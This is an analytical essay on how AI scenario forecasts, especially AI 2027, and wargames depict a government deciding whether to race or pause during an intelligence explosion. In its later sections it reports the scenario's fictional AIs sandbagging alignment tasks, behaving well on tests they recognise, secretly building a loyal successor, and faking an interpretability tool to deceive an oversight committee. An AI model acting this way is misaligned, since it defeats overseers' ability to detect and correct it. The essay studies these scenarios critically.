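# How AI scenario forecasts model the government's decision during an intelligence explosion

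## What the decision is and how it has been studied

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most AI research and so speed up their own improvement. The decision point is the moment when a government that has learned of one must choose whether the leading developer continues at full speed. There is no past case to study, so forecasters, essayists and wargame designers have invented cases. Their accounts differ in who decides, what the deciders know and what they choose. They also differ in how they were produced, which matters a good deal to how credible they are.

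### How AI research could speed itself up

In an intelligence explosion, an AI system that can write research code and run experiments helps its developer build a better system sooner, and the better system then does more of the research, faster. The forecaster Eli Lifland describes the process in roughly these terms in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety interview podcast AXRP. Lifland helped write AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 that follows a fictional American company and its Chinese rival through an intelligence explosion.

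The forecast behind that scenario concentrates on software. AI improves because developers use more computing power and because they find algorithms that get more capability from the same amount. Developers can use a better algorithm in the next training run almost at once, but they have to wait for factories to produce a better chip at scale. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) therefore ask how likely and how fast a "software-driven" explosion would be, meaning vast improvement within months or years that comes mainly from using computing power more efficiently.

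They measure the loop's strength by the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI doing research than they would without it. At a multiplier of 10, algorithmic progress that would take a year without AI takes about five weeks.

The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress. AI 2027 attributes about half of ordinary AI progress to growth in computing power, which continues at its usual pace, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI progress as a whole about five times faster. The multiplier is also a relative speed, and does not measure how much remains to discover. For example, human researchers might halve the cost of training a given model every year and reach physical limits after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, and progress would reach the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

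Bottlenecks also limit the multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. They guess that it would speed up coding about a hundredfold but research as a whole only about fivefold, because experiments would still take time and people would still have to interpret the results. If coding took up half of all research time and then became instantaneous, research would go only twice as fast.

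In Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast, officials would have about a year between the arrival of the superhuman coder and that of superintelligence, an AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. Their 80 percent interval runs from about three months to more than seventy years. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. The width of the interval is probably more important to a government than the median, because officials who are told that AI now does all the coding could have months or decades to decide.

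### The choices open to a government

A company could set its own pace, but governments become involved because they have powers that companies lack. A government can restrain a developer by law, order or contract. It can fund the developer, steer computing power towards it, or take it over. It can also negotiate with a rival state, which no company can do with much authority. Once officials have these powers and know what is happening, leaving the company alone is also a choice. In AI 2027, a White House staffer sends the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation.

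The options for the pace of AI development range from racing to slowing down to pausing. Racing means continuing to develop more capable AI as fast as possible, usually to stay ahead of a rival. Slowing down means continuing development at a reduced speed, or with weaker systems that are easier to check. Pausing means stopping the development of more capable systems for a time. The usual reason for slowing down or pausing is misalignment, which is when an AI system has goals other than those its developers meant to give it. Researchers need time to find out whether a system is misaligned and to fix it if so.

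A pause reduces the lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the leading developer's present capability. The progress multiplier makes each month of lead look much more valuable. Suppose the rival is two months behind and AI speeds up algorithmic research tenfold on both sides. Those two months then contain about twenty months of progress at the ordinary pace, so a two-month pause could give away an advantage that used to take that long to build. A pause longer than the lead puts the rival ahead unless the rival pauses too, which is why negotiation keeps coming up alongside proposals to stop.

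How tightly the government controls the company is separate from how fast the company develops AI. A private company under light regulation can choose to slow down, and a nationalised laboratory can race. In AI 2027, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and later wiretaps its employees, all to win the race. An agreed pause would presumably need strict control, since somebody would have to check that the machines are idle.

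The literature shows that nationalisation tells us little about the pace of AI development unless we also know what the government did with its control. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that has written a set of AI scenarios for policymakers, counts nationalisation of domestic companies among the signs of an escalating US–China rivalry. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) found that nationalisation gave players in its role-play games their best chance of a good ending, especially when international agreements backed it up.

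### What scenarios, essays and forecasts can show

A written scenario has to spell out each step, including who learns of the new system, in which month, from which briefing, and why they respond as they do. The AI 2027 team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (structured role-plays in which people act as governments, companies or other parties in a crisis) and on comments from more than 100 people.

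Failed attempts to write a scenario are sometimes informative. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write a happy ending in which solving the alignment problem takes longer than a slowdown of two or three months, but they could not find geopolitical assumptions for it that seemed realistic. Their failure reflects how a handful of people picture the world, and an author with different ideas about Beijing or Washington might succeed.

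Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole less likely. If a story depends on ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance. Lifland openly accepts this trade-off. The team tried to get the broad outline right and to be specific elsewhere, even when the specifics were unlikely. He recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the goals that the scenario assigns to its AI.

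Choosing the most likely event at every step does not fix the method either because, as Lifland also explains, it makes the scenario too uneventful. Suppose each month carries a 3 percent chance of something extraordinary. In any single month, the most likely outcome is that nothing extraordinary happens, so an author who goes month by month will leave such events out. Yet over two years, if the months are independent, the chance of at least one is 52 percent. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably erred on the uneventful side.

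One alternative is to write many scenarios at once. The Centre for Future Generations started from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether a binding international agreement exists. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The Centre discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and then revised these with outside experts. This method guards against writers becoming too attached to a single plot, but their judgment still shapes the scenarios through the questions they choose and the combinations they discard.

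Essays present a forecaster's reasoning without a story. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote AI 2027 in livelier prose, lists what the work changed his mind about. One item is that AI-enabled hacking will frighten people before AI-enabled bioterrorism does. A reader can dispute that claim without disputing an entire plot. The weakness of essays as evidence about governments is that nobody plays the other side, so a foreign leader makes only the moves that the essayist thought of.

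Forecasts give numerical predictions that can later be checked against events. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. One question asked for the probability that the rate of AI progress more than triples if AI matches top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. The question is clear, but the sample is small and the answers are conditional on AI reaching that level. The question also concerns the speed of AI progress, and a government could respond to a tripling in many ways.

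### What exercises with human players can show

PolicyEd, an educational site of the Hoover Institution, defines wargames as having human players who are immersed in a scenario, bound by rules, and motivated by the consequences of the outcomes. The main advantage over a written scenario or essay is that players can surprise the designer. They face opponents who want to beat them, and they make bargains and mistakes that no single author would have written.

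Most of the methodological writing comes from the military. Rubel, who then ran the wargaming department of the US Naval War College, argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that games suit problems so poorly understood that no one can list the relevant variables. Games produce "indicative" knowledge: it can point to possibilities and likely links between cause and effect, but it is conditional on the game. He would exclude events that produce only participants' opinions, however senior the participants.

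Players also behave differently from the people they represent. Rubel finds them more aggressive than real commanders, because no lives are at stake, no subordinates object to the risk, and players don't have to plan for what happens after the game ends. This is a concern for exercises meant to show whether a president would race. Who plays each role also matters. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which teams play states and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. They noticed that even American participants struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

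Rubel distinguishes rigidly assessed games, in which rules and tables determine the result of each move, from freely assessed games, in which umpires do. The umpires may work backwards from a situation that the sponsor wants the players to face. Freely assessed games can reveal a flaw in a plan, but Rubel denies that they can show who would win. *Intelligence Rising* relies heavily on the facilitator's judgment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the facilitator decides on the spot how an attempt to nationalise a company turns out and how safe an advanced AI system is, and that facilitators varied somewhat in how they made these decisions.

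Rubel's most relevant example is the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000. The scenario put American forces on the brink of war, and the designers wanted to study fast decisions by commanders in the field. The umpires therefore played the national leadership through a small cell of experts, which the game's directors pressed to decide quickly. The cell decided quickly and aggressively, the commanders struck first and won, and the assessment afterwards credited their computer networks. Rubel thinks the assessment is worthless because no real government would have decided like that. The game's timetable had produced the political decision, which is what an exercise about an intelligence explosion is meant to study.

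### Why reaching an outcome does not give a probability

A scenario that ends in a race shows at most that its authors could get there by steps they found believable. AI 2027 has two endings, but that does not make them equally likely. The team wrote the race ending first, then added a branch because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful ending. Counting endings across a larger set of scenarios does not show how likely each outcome is either, because scenarios can be chosen for reasons other than likelihood. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful AI models are publicly available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it did this because misuse matters more for policy, not because the benign version is unlikely. It considered giving its scenarios probabilities and decided against it.

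For exercises the gap can be written down. The chance that a government races is a sum over all the situations s in which it might find itself:

P(race) = Σ P(race | s) × P(s)

An exercise puts players into one situation, s, so at best it gives evidence about P(race | s), the probability of racing in that situation, with those players under those rules. It gives no evidence about P(s), the probability that the situation arises, because the designer picked the situation for being interesting. A single run gives little evidence even about P(race | s). Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that organisers generally play a traditional wargame only once, so they have no control case to show which feature of the game produced the result.

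Repeating a game provides less evidence about real decisions than one would hope. In 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators gave the deploying team that choice in almost every game. If the games were independent trials, about forty without a delay would put the chance of a delay below about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But they were far from independent. Three people facilitated all the games, which they had helped design, and then co-wrote the study, and the players came largely from circles already interested in AI strategy and AI risk. The result is striking evidence of how such people play this game, but the 7 percent figure should not be applied to real companies, still less to governments.

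RAND, an American policy research organisation, has done more runs than that. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion of an AI crisis. Rich Girven counts 52 runs across nine scenarios. He says they are meant for preparedness, not prediction, which seems the right way to use them.

The different kinds of source are not independent, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence. AI 2027 drew on exercises, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 outside experts who commented on the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it turned up across games. The organisation did not allow for the same senior people attending one game after another and saying much the same thing at each.

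## AI 2027: what officials learn and do before the vote

### Who wrote AI 2027 and how

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI, published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, its director, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI until he left in 2024. He wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander then rewrote it. Larsen had founded a group that advises policymakers, but the team's main expertise is in forecasting AI capabilities and chip supply. The team presumably relied more on outside reviewers and exercises to predict how governments would behave.

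Dozens of specialists in AI governance commented on drafts of AI 2027, and the team also ran tabletop exercises, but the exercises can support only part of the story. The version on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen it. The team starts there because it thinks major government intervention is unlikely before then. Players' choices in that version can show what a government might do next, but not whether the theft would happen or how officials would respond to their first briefing, because both come before play begins.

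The scenario's dates are early even by the team's own estimates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and that other members had later medians. He suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast" scenario. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Max Harms writes that, as far as he can tell, nobody associated with the project expects events to move as fast as the scenario depicts.

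The pace of events matters more to the government's part in the story than the year they happen. Officials have about seven months between their first briefing and the discovery that an AI system is misaligned. If they had three years, Congress could hold hearings and pass a law, and an election might replace the President.

Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, reports that more than a million people read AI 2027 in the first few weeks, including Vice President JD Vance. Its predictions about officials are harder to test once officials have read it, because they may act differently as a result.

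### January and February: a briefing about hacking

In the scenario's January 2027, the leading American company, OpenBrain, has a system called Agent-2 that triples the pace of its algorithmic research. The company's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. The team cannot tell from its tests whether Agent-2 would try to do this. OpenBrain cites the danger when it decides not to release the model, but it also wants to focus on using Agent-2 for its own research.

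According to a side note in AI 2027, only 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do. Several Chinese spies also know. Fifteen of the officials work at the White House, ten each at the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the federal cybersecurity agency, and five at the US AI Safety Institute, the only body on the list set up to study AI safety. The other 45 officials are likely to see Agent-2 first as a matter of security or national power.

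In February, OpenBrain chooses to present Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute. Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company sets out to alert and scare the President with demonstrations, then lobbies him for help in going faster. If the company stayed silent and he heard from a whistleblower, he might nationalise it. If he supports the company, he can cut red tape, override state laws and perhaps hold back its competitors. The company doesn't try to win over Congress or the courts in the same way, because AI 2027 expects both to be too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to stop it. The government therefore learns about the intelligence explosion mainly from a company that wants a particular response.

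The officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, and they find weaknesses faster than defenders can fix them. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is then in the news.

In his Astral Codex Ten essay on what he learned from the project, Alexander expects governments to face intense pressure to step in once AI masters cyberwarfare. He thinks this hurts the case for a pause, because nobody will want China's automated hackers to get ahead. He expects companies to end up under the kind of control that applies to uranium miners, short of full nationalisation. In AI 2027, officials first encounter advanced AI as a weapon, so they naturally ask who has the better one. If the finding about escape and self-copying had alarmed them first, they might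 have asked whether anyone could control it.

The staffer's memo to the President lists options for who should control OpenBrain, up to nationalisation. The scenario mentions no option to slow the company's research. Some cabinet officials think nationalisation is premature. The President defers to his advisers, technology industry leaders who warn him that it would ruin a valuable company. He holds off and adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense.

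Kokotajlo explains this mild outcome as the result of bargaining. The White House can threaten to use emergency powers against the company, and the chief executive can threaten to fight in court and in public. Both sides would rather avoid that fight, so they settle their relationship by contract. The President's restraint in the story therefore doesn't depend only on his advisers, although a president with different advisers might demand more from the company.

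Patel doubted that a president would respond to a demonstration as AI 2027 requires. A Washington journalist had told him that politicians were not even aware of the possibility of much stronger AI. Patel asked why a president who sees an AI remote worker would infer that superintelligence is coming, rather than expect a better remote worker two years later. Kokotajlo conceded that the team was uncertain, and that a company could probably keep the President uninformed if it wanted to. The objection is weaker against the February briefing, where officials only have to understand that the system is a very good hacker. They don't take seriously the claim that superintelligence is coming until August.

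### The theft of Agent-2

The President's new security requirements come too late to prevent the theft of Agent-2. China has been merging its AI research around a single company, DeepCent, since mid-2026, and its intelligence services have been planning to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. They expect only one chance, because OpenBrain would tighten its security afterwards, so they have had to choose between stealing an early model and waiting for a better one. Once Chinese leaders recognise how important Agent-2 is, they order the theft. OpenBrain notices it and tells the White House.

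The White House first puts military and intelligence staff into OpenBrain's security team, with orders to prevent another theft. Closing every fast connection out of the datacentres would be the simplest robust protection, but training needs some of those connections. The new team shuts most external links and keeps the ones between training sites, with more monitoring and an extra layer of encryption. This is an early choice of speed over safety, though nobody in the story seems to treat it as a major decision.

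The President then retaliates by authorising cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has by now moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to a heavily protected site with no outside connections. Tensions rise, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. DeepCent works to get Agent-2 running efficiently to speed up Chinese research.

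The theft is the easier part to believe. According to Rodriguez, security experts at major AI laboratories have told Kokotajlo that the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated their companies already and could take what it really wanted. This evidence is second-hand and anonymous, but the experts have little reason to exaggerate their own weakness.

The response to the theft is more open to doubt. A government could take a theft as a reason to slow down, since China may also steal whatever OpenBrain builds next. Officials in the scenario never consider this. They conclude that they are in an arms race, and the scenario's later events follow from that conclusion. Their reaction is believable and probably the likelier one, but it rests on the authors' judgment. The exercise on the project's website starts after the theft, so its players never choose how to respond in the first days.

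### May to July: who stays outside the circle

By March, OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder that quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress. The President and his advisers see an early version in a briefing, and by May they agree that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly everything people can do) is probably imminent, but they disagree about its consequences. For now, they focus on security.

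The Defense Department contract now requires everyone working on OpenBrain's models to have a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one quickly. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and some AI safety sympathisers, who it fears will become whistleblowers. This measure against Chinese espionage therefore also removes some of the people most likely to warn officials that something is wrong. One spy remains and keeps passing secrets to Beijing.

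America's allies know almost nothing. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement counts only release outside the company as deployment, and OpenBrain is using its best models internally. The European Union is also behind because OpenBrain has not deployed those models there. This legal gap is plausible, and any rule that takes effect on release would have it. It is harder to believe that allied governments would learn so little by other means. Chinese intelligence has a source inside OpenBrain until August, yet Britain, which has its own intelligence services and close ties to Washington, remains uninformed. Because the allies are excluded, no friendly government in the scenario is pressing the President to negotiate or slow down.

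The trailing American companies make the only organised attempt to slow OpenBrain in these months. In July they release systems that nearly match what OpenBrain had in January, and they call for immediate regulation because they see they are losing. The call fails because OpenBrain already has the President's support. Their motive is commercial, but they understand the technology and could tell the White House things OpenBrain would rather leave out.

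How late their call comes depends on how far behind they are. Harms thinks the scenario too quickly assumes one leading company, when there could be many competitors racing each other. The AI 2027 team replied that most industries have a leader, and that in an intelligence explosion even a small head start becomes a large gap in capability. The second point holds once the progress multiplier is high, but the multiplier is much lower in the spring, when several companies could be close together. If they were, the President would hear competing accounts of what AI can do and how safe it is while he could still act on them.

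The public has little influence either, although it disapproves of OpenBrain. In July, OpenBrain responds to its competitors by releasing a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini. Outside evaluators find that, after further training on public data, the model gives amateurs alarmingly good help with biological weapons. OpenBrain's net approval is minus 35 percent. Even so, the team predicts that only 4 percent of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 polling, partly because the most frightening capabilities stay secret and partly because few issues ever score highly on that question (climate change had scored 1 percent shortly before they wrote). The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thinks the team underestimates how unhappy people would be about autonomous hacking systems. Alexander told Patel that the team was quite uncertain how much opposition civil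 society would mount.

### August: the White House recognises the intelligence explosion

In August, the White House realizes that an intelligence explosion is under way. When AI made research two or three times faster, officials could think of it as the equivalent of good personal assistants. Now AI systems are plainly doing most of the research. They make OpenBrain's research 25 times faster, up from 3 times in January and 10 times in June. DeepCent is two months behind, with research going 10 times faster.

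A multiplier of 2 or 3 leaves time for the usual process of reports, meetings and budgets. At 25, OpenBrain makes about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress every month. DeepCent makes ten months' worth, so OpenBrain's lead grows by roughly fifteen months' worth each month. Defence officials start to take seriously the possibility that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, or that a six-month lead might be enough to leave an opponent blind and defenceless in cyberwarfare. They had treated both as hypothetical a year earlier.

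The President, who is used to people flattering him and later betraying him, wonders whether the AI systems could be doing the same. He asks OpenBrain, which tells him that its systems have passed extensive tests and are fully obedient. The scenario describes no independent body that could give him a second opinion, so even if he remains suspicious, he has nothing to act on. Kokotajlo summed up the underlying problem to Patel by saying that the government lacks the expertise and the companies lack the right incentives.

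The White House therefore turns its attention back to China. Its officials believe they must keep developing more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China. They tighten restrictions on chip exports and order wiretaps on OpenBrain's employees, which expose the last Chinese spy. They also give their closest intelligence allies some useful information and limited access to Agent-3, to build goodwill in case of a conflict.

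Based on the scenario's own numbers, the White House may have more time for a slowdown than it thinks. Suppose "two months behind" means that DeepCent is where OpenBrain stood in June. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 in those two months, so the gap contains between 20 and 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. DeepCent, at a multiplier of 10, would need two to five months to cover it. This estimate ignores computing power and any further theft, and American officials might not know DeepCent's speed. Still, how long OpenBrain can slow down without losing its lead depends on how long DeepCent needs to catch up, which could be well over two months.

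### The contingency plans

The White House prepares several plans in case the US loses its lead. The first would use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the President emergency powers over industry, to take the trailing companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, compared with DeepCent's 10 percent. AI 2027 notes that the plan would create huge political and legal problems if the other chief executives resisted, though the government might be able to buy them off. The Pentagon is also to plan physical attacks on Chinese datacentres as a last resort.

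A much smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI system goes rogue. They and OpenBrain agree to build an emergency system for shutting down any datacentre where someone detects suspicious activity. Most officials doubt they will need it. The intelligence agencies mainly fear that a rogue AI would escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary, and they worry much less about what it could do alone.

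Diplomats sketch an arms-control treaty. It might apply if AI threatened to overturn nuclear deterrence, or if someone found evidence of a rogue system and both countries wanted to halt research until they understood it. Large datacentres are hard to hide, and nuclear treaties provide a starting point for checking compliance. But monitoring AI would add new technical problems to the political ones, and officials prefer to extend America's lead. China fears losing and so has strong reason to want a treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no result.

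AI 2027 says little about why treaties rank so low, but much of the explanation is in its numbers. A treaty in August would freeze an American advantage that Washington expects to grow, so it looks like a concession. The events that would make a halt attractive to both sides have not happened yet, or at least nobody knows of them. Extending the lead, unlike a treaty, also doesn't require Beijing's agreement.

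Alexander's essay contains an argument against this ranking. If superintelligence gives whoever gets it first a decisive advantage, a country that expects to come second by a few months may try something desperate, such as attacking the leader's datacentres. He adds that, in the best case, the same situation could create an opening for a deal. A longer American lead would then make China's position worse and a desperate move more tempting. In the scenario, China's leaders are already debating such moves in August. Doves want to try to steal the weights again, and hawks want to move against Taiwan, which makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips.

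The low ranking of treaties also depends on America being ahead. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project bases this lead on computing power. It expects China to concentrate about 10 percent of the world's total in one project, and the leading American project to have 15 to 20 percent. Harms doubts that China would clearly be falling behind, and the host of AI Explained thinks the team underestimates the chance that China catches up or overtakes America. If the two countries were level, Washington would have no lead to protect and would give up much less by signing a treaty. But it would also be more frightened, and might seize the datacentres instead. I don't think the scenario settles which effect would be stronger.

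Harms also objects that the team expects the Trump administration to have basically sane and predictable AI policy. The White House of August 2027 does look orderly, with separate groups working on separate plans. The team conceded that the quality of the administration's policy varied wildly, but said it sometimes took good advice on AI, citing its turn against selling China the H20, an advanced Nvidia chip. One decision about chips is weak evidence of eight months of consistent behaviour. A more erratic White House could strike a sudden deal with Beijing or order an attack that its own officials had meant as a last resort.

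### September: evidence inside the company

In September, OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and raises the multiplier to about 50. It is misaligned and secretly planning to make its successor loyal to itself. Older AI systems that monitor Agent-4 find that it does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been working to do them badly. Other tests suggest that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover more than its work requires. None of this is conclusive, but the company's alignment researchers find it worrying enough to write an internal memo.

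The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested but hesitate, because the evidence is circumstantial and because DeepCent is two months behind, a reason for racing that they have adopted from the White House.

Officials had planned the emergency shutdown and imagined a joint halt with China for a situation close to this one. Both plans work only if someone tells the government. It has had its own people on OpenBrain's security team since February, but their job is to stop thefts, and Agent-4 now handles the company's cybersecurity. The scenario does not describe anyone at OpenBrain sending the memo to the White House before a whistleblower leaks it to the press in October.

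## AI 2027: the leaked memo, the vote and the two endings

### A memo without proof

The September memo is based partly on probes of Agent-4's internal activity and on the noise test, which improved some of the model's alignment work but little else. An appendix to AI 2027 adds evidence from models that OpenBrain's researchers deliberately misaligned in order to study them. The researchers found that the company's methods would not remove such misalignment or reliably detect it.

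This last finding makes good test results much less reassuring, since a misaligned Agent-4 would produce them too, but it doesn't show that Agent-4 is misaligned. Colleagues who are less worried can answer that probes raise false alarms, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm on secure servers with Agent-3 watching it. More of the same testing wouldn't settle the argument, because Agent-4 recognises the tests, which are shorter and simpler than its daily work, and behaves well in them.

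Both endings depend on OpenBrain discovering Agent-4's scheming, which it could easily have missed. The noise test works only because Agent-4 guessed wrongly which other tasks the researchers would use for comparison, and the AI 2027 team thinks it very plausible that a real company would miss scheming of this kind. Without the discovery there would be no memo to leak, and officials would probably keep racing without ever facing a decision about Agent-4.

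### The leak and the reaction to it

In October, a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times, and the public learns that Agent-4 exists. The article also covers tests of Agent-4's ability to help make biological weapons, persuade people and do most white-collar jobs, so readers who don't care about misalignment have other reasons to be angry. By this point AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment has risen by about one percentage point in a year.

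In AI 2027, Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority. Technology companies and intelligence agencies respond that America is in an arms race it has to win. One in five Americans now names AI as the country's most important problem. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to the backlash.

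Allied governments discover that the United States has been placating them by showing them obsolete models. European leaders accuse it of creating a rogue AI. They hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them, but the summits do not change what happens in either branch.

Critics doubt this reaction for opposite reasons. Max Harms, in his commentary for MIRI, expects many serious people to call the newspaper hyperbolic and go back to talking about beating China. He reads the 20 percent figure as a sign that the vast majority still don't take AI seriously. If he is right, the White House could perhaps survive the scandal. Inference Magazine's reviewer argues that other countries would matter more than AI 2027 suggests, and calls the story's treatment of them a Bay Area view. If the reviewer is right, allies would have found out sooner and had some way to press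 their demands.

Before the memo leaked, OpenBrain's leaders had read it, held tense meetings about it and kept Agent-4 running. The backlash, whatever its size, shifts the decision from them to the government.

### The Oversight Committee and the arguments it hears

By now the White House is worried about misalignment, about more ordinary problems such as job losses, and about the power OpenBrain has gathered. It amends its contract with the company to create the Oversight Committee, where several government employees sit alongside OpenBrain's leaders, so the people who built Agent-4 will help judge it. Congress, the allies and rival companies have no seats. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down after intense protests by employees.

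The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project now depends on a system that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of an AI takeover.

Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. They see two ways to slow down without losing the lead. The government could sabotage the Chinese project, which would probably take physical strikes, or it could negotiate a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely to them.

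There is a third option, which the White House has already planned for. In August, officials worked out how to take the trailing American companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain. In AI 2027, nobody appears to raise this plan at the committee, although it rescues America's position in the slowdown branch. Members might have found a slowdown less frightening if they had heard about it.

The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets additional safety training and more sophisticated monitoring while research continues at almost full speed. The offer is shrewd because it lets a wavering member vote for both safety and the race. But the extra training might only teach Agent-4 to hide better, and the researchers have just shown that they couldn't tell the difference.

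### Two votes on the same evidence

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race branch and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown branch. The branches are identical until the vote, so they diverge only because two of the ten members vote differently.

AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to immense public pressure and the committee members' own fear of misalignment. Both exist before the branches divide. The public backlash has already happened, and many people in the administration are frightened, though they try not to show it. The leak forces the committee to choose but doesn't determine its choice, since the same pressure and fear don't produce a majority for slowing down in the race branch.

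The way the team wrote the endings explains this. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with an interview podcast, that the first draft ended in the race because each step seemed the most plausible continuation of the last. For the second ending, the team assumed an acceptable outcome and looked for the smallest change to the story that could plausibly lead there. Moving two votes is a very small change. It shows where the team thinks events could turn, but it isn't a theory of what would turn them.

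Public pressure looks like the weaker of the two reasons. A month later in the race branch, most Americans favour negotiating with China, but the President refuses. He has an election to think about, but it is a year away, and the company's leaders on the committee don't face voters.

The members' own fear could matter more, but Harms doubts that political leaders would feel it. In his experience, how worried people are about misalignment depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. He expects leaders who are used to managing people to conclude that they need better oversight, which is roughly what the chief executive is offering. The worried researchers think a fundamentally different kind of AI is needed. Harms holds this view tentatively and adds that influential engineers might see it differently from the political leaders.

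The committee's make-up could also decide the vote without anyone changing their mind. If all the executives wanted to race and all the officials wanted to slow down, a committee of six executives and four officials would vote to race, and swapping those numbers would reverse the result. The scenario doesn't include the number on each side or any member's vote. In a real case, the White House would largely settle the make-up when it negotiated the contract, before anyone presented the evidence.

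### After the vote to continue

In the race branch, OpenBrain announces new safety measures but makes only quick fixes, such as editing the written rules for its models and doing some retraining. These remove the warning signs that might have persuaded the committee to reconsider, but they don't solve the problem. The company's leaders think the fixes worked, and Agent-4 goes on as before, but more cautiously.

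Agent-4's main task is to design a successor, Agent-5, and it designs one whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. The alignment team grows more suspicious and writes more urgent memos, but the company ignores them as it has ignored earlier ones. After some debate, OpenBrain begins using Agent-5 internally in November.

From then on, the committee can't rely on the evidence it sees. Agent-5 understands what would make the members stop and what would make them trust it more, and it manages the evidence accordingly. For example, it builds a tool for reading AI systems' thoughts that gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The members had already decided that things were probably fine, so they are easy to persuade. They give Agent-5 more autonomy and are jubilant at the prospect of beating China.

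DeepCent is now three months behind. The General Secretary understands that the United States could soon be able to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have scared him about misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. In August, American diplomats had asked whether both countries might halt research if someone found evidence of a rogue system, and both governments now have such evidence. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees.

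Inference Magazine's review of AI 2027 calls this extremely unrealistic. The reviewer argues that great powers want a stable balance, and that a rival who fears losing its nuclear deterrent is dangerous, so nobody in Washington would be jubilant. The reviewer notes that Bertrand Russell once proposed that America threaten or even start a war before the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb. America did neither, which supports the reviewer's argument. But it also kept building bombs, and in the scenario China's offer would require America to stop building. The precedent is better evidence that a leading power will hold back from attacking than that it will give up a lead.

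The President turns down the treaty because he is ahead, which also looks odd given Kokotajlo's account of the team's exercises. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that probably a majority of games had strong demand for a deal, and that the main obstacle was each side's fear that the other would cheat. A president who refused because he couldn't check Chinese compliance would fit those games better.

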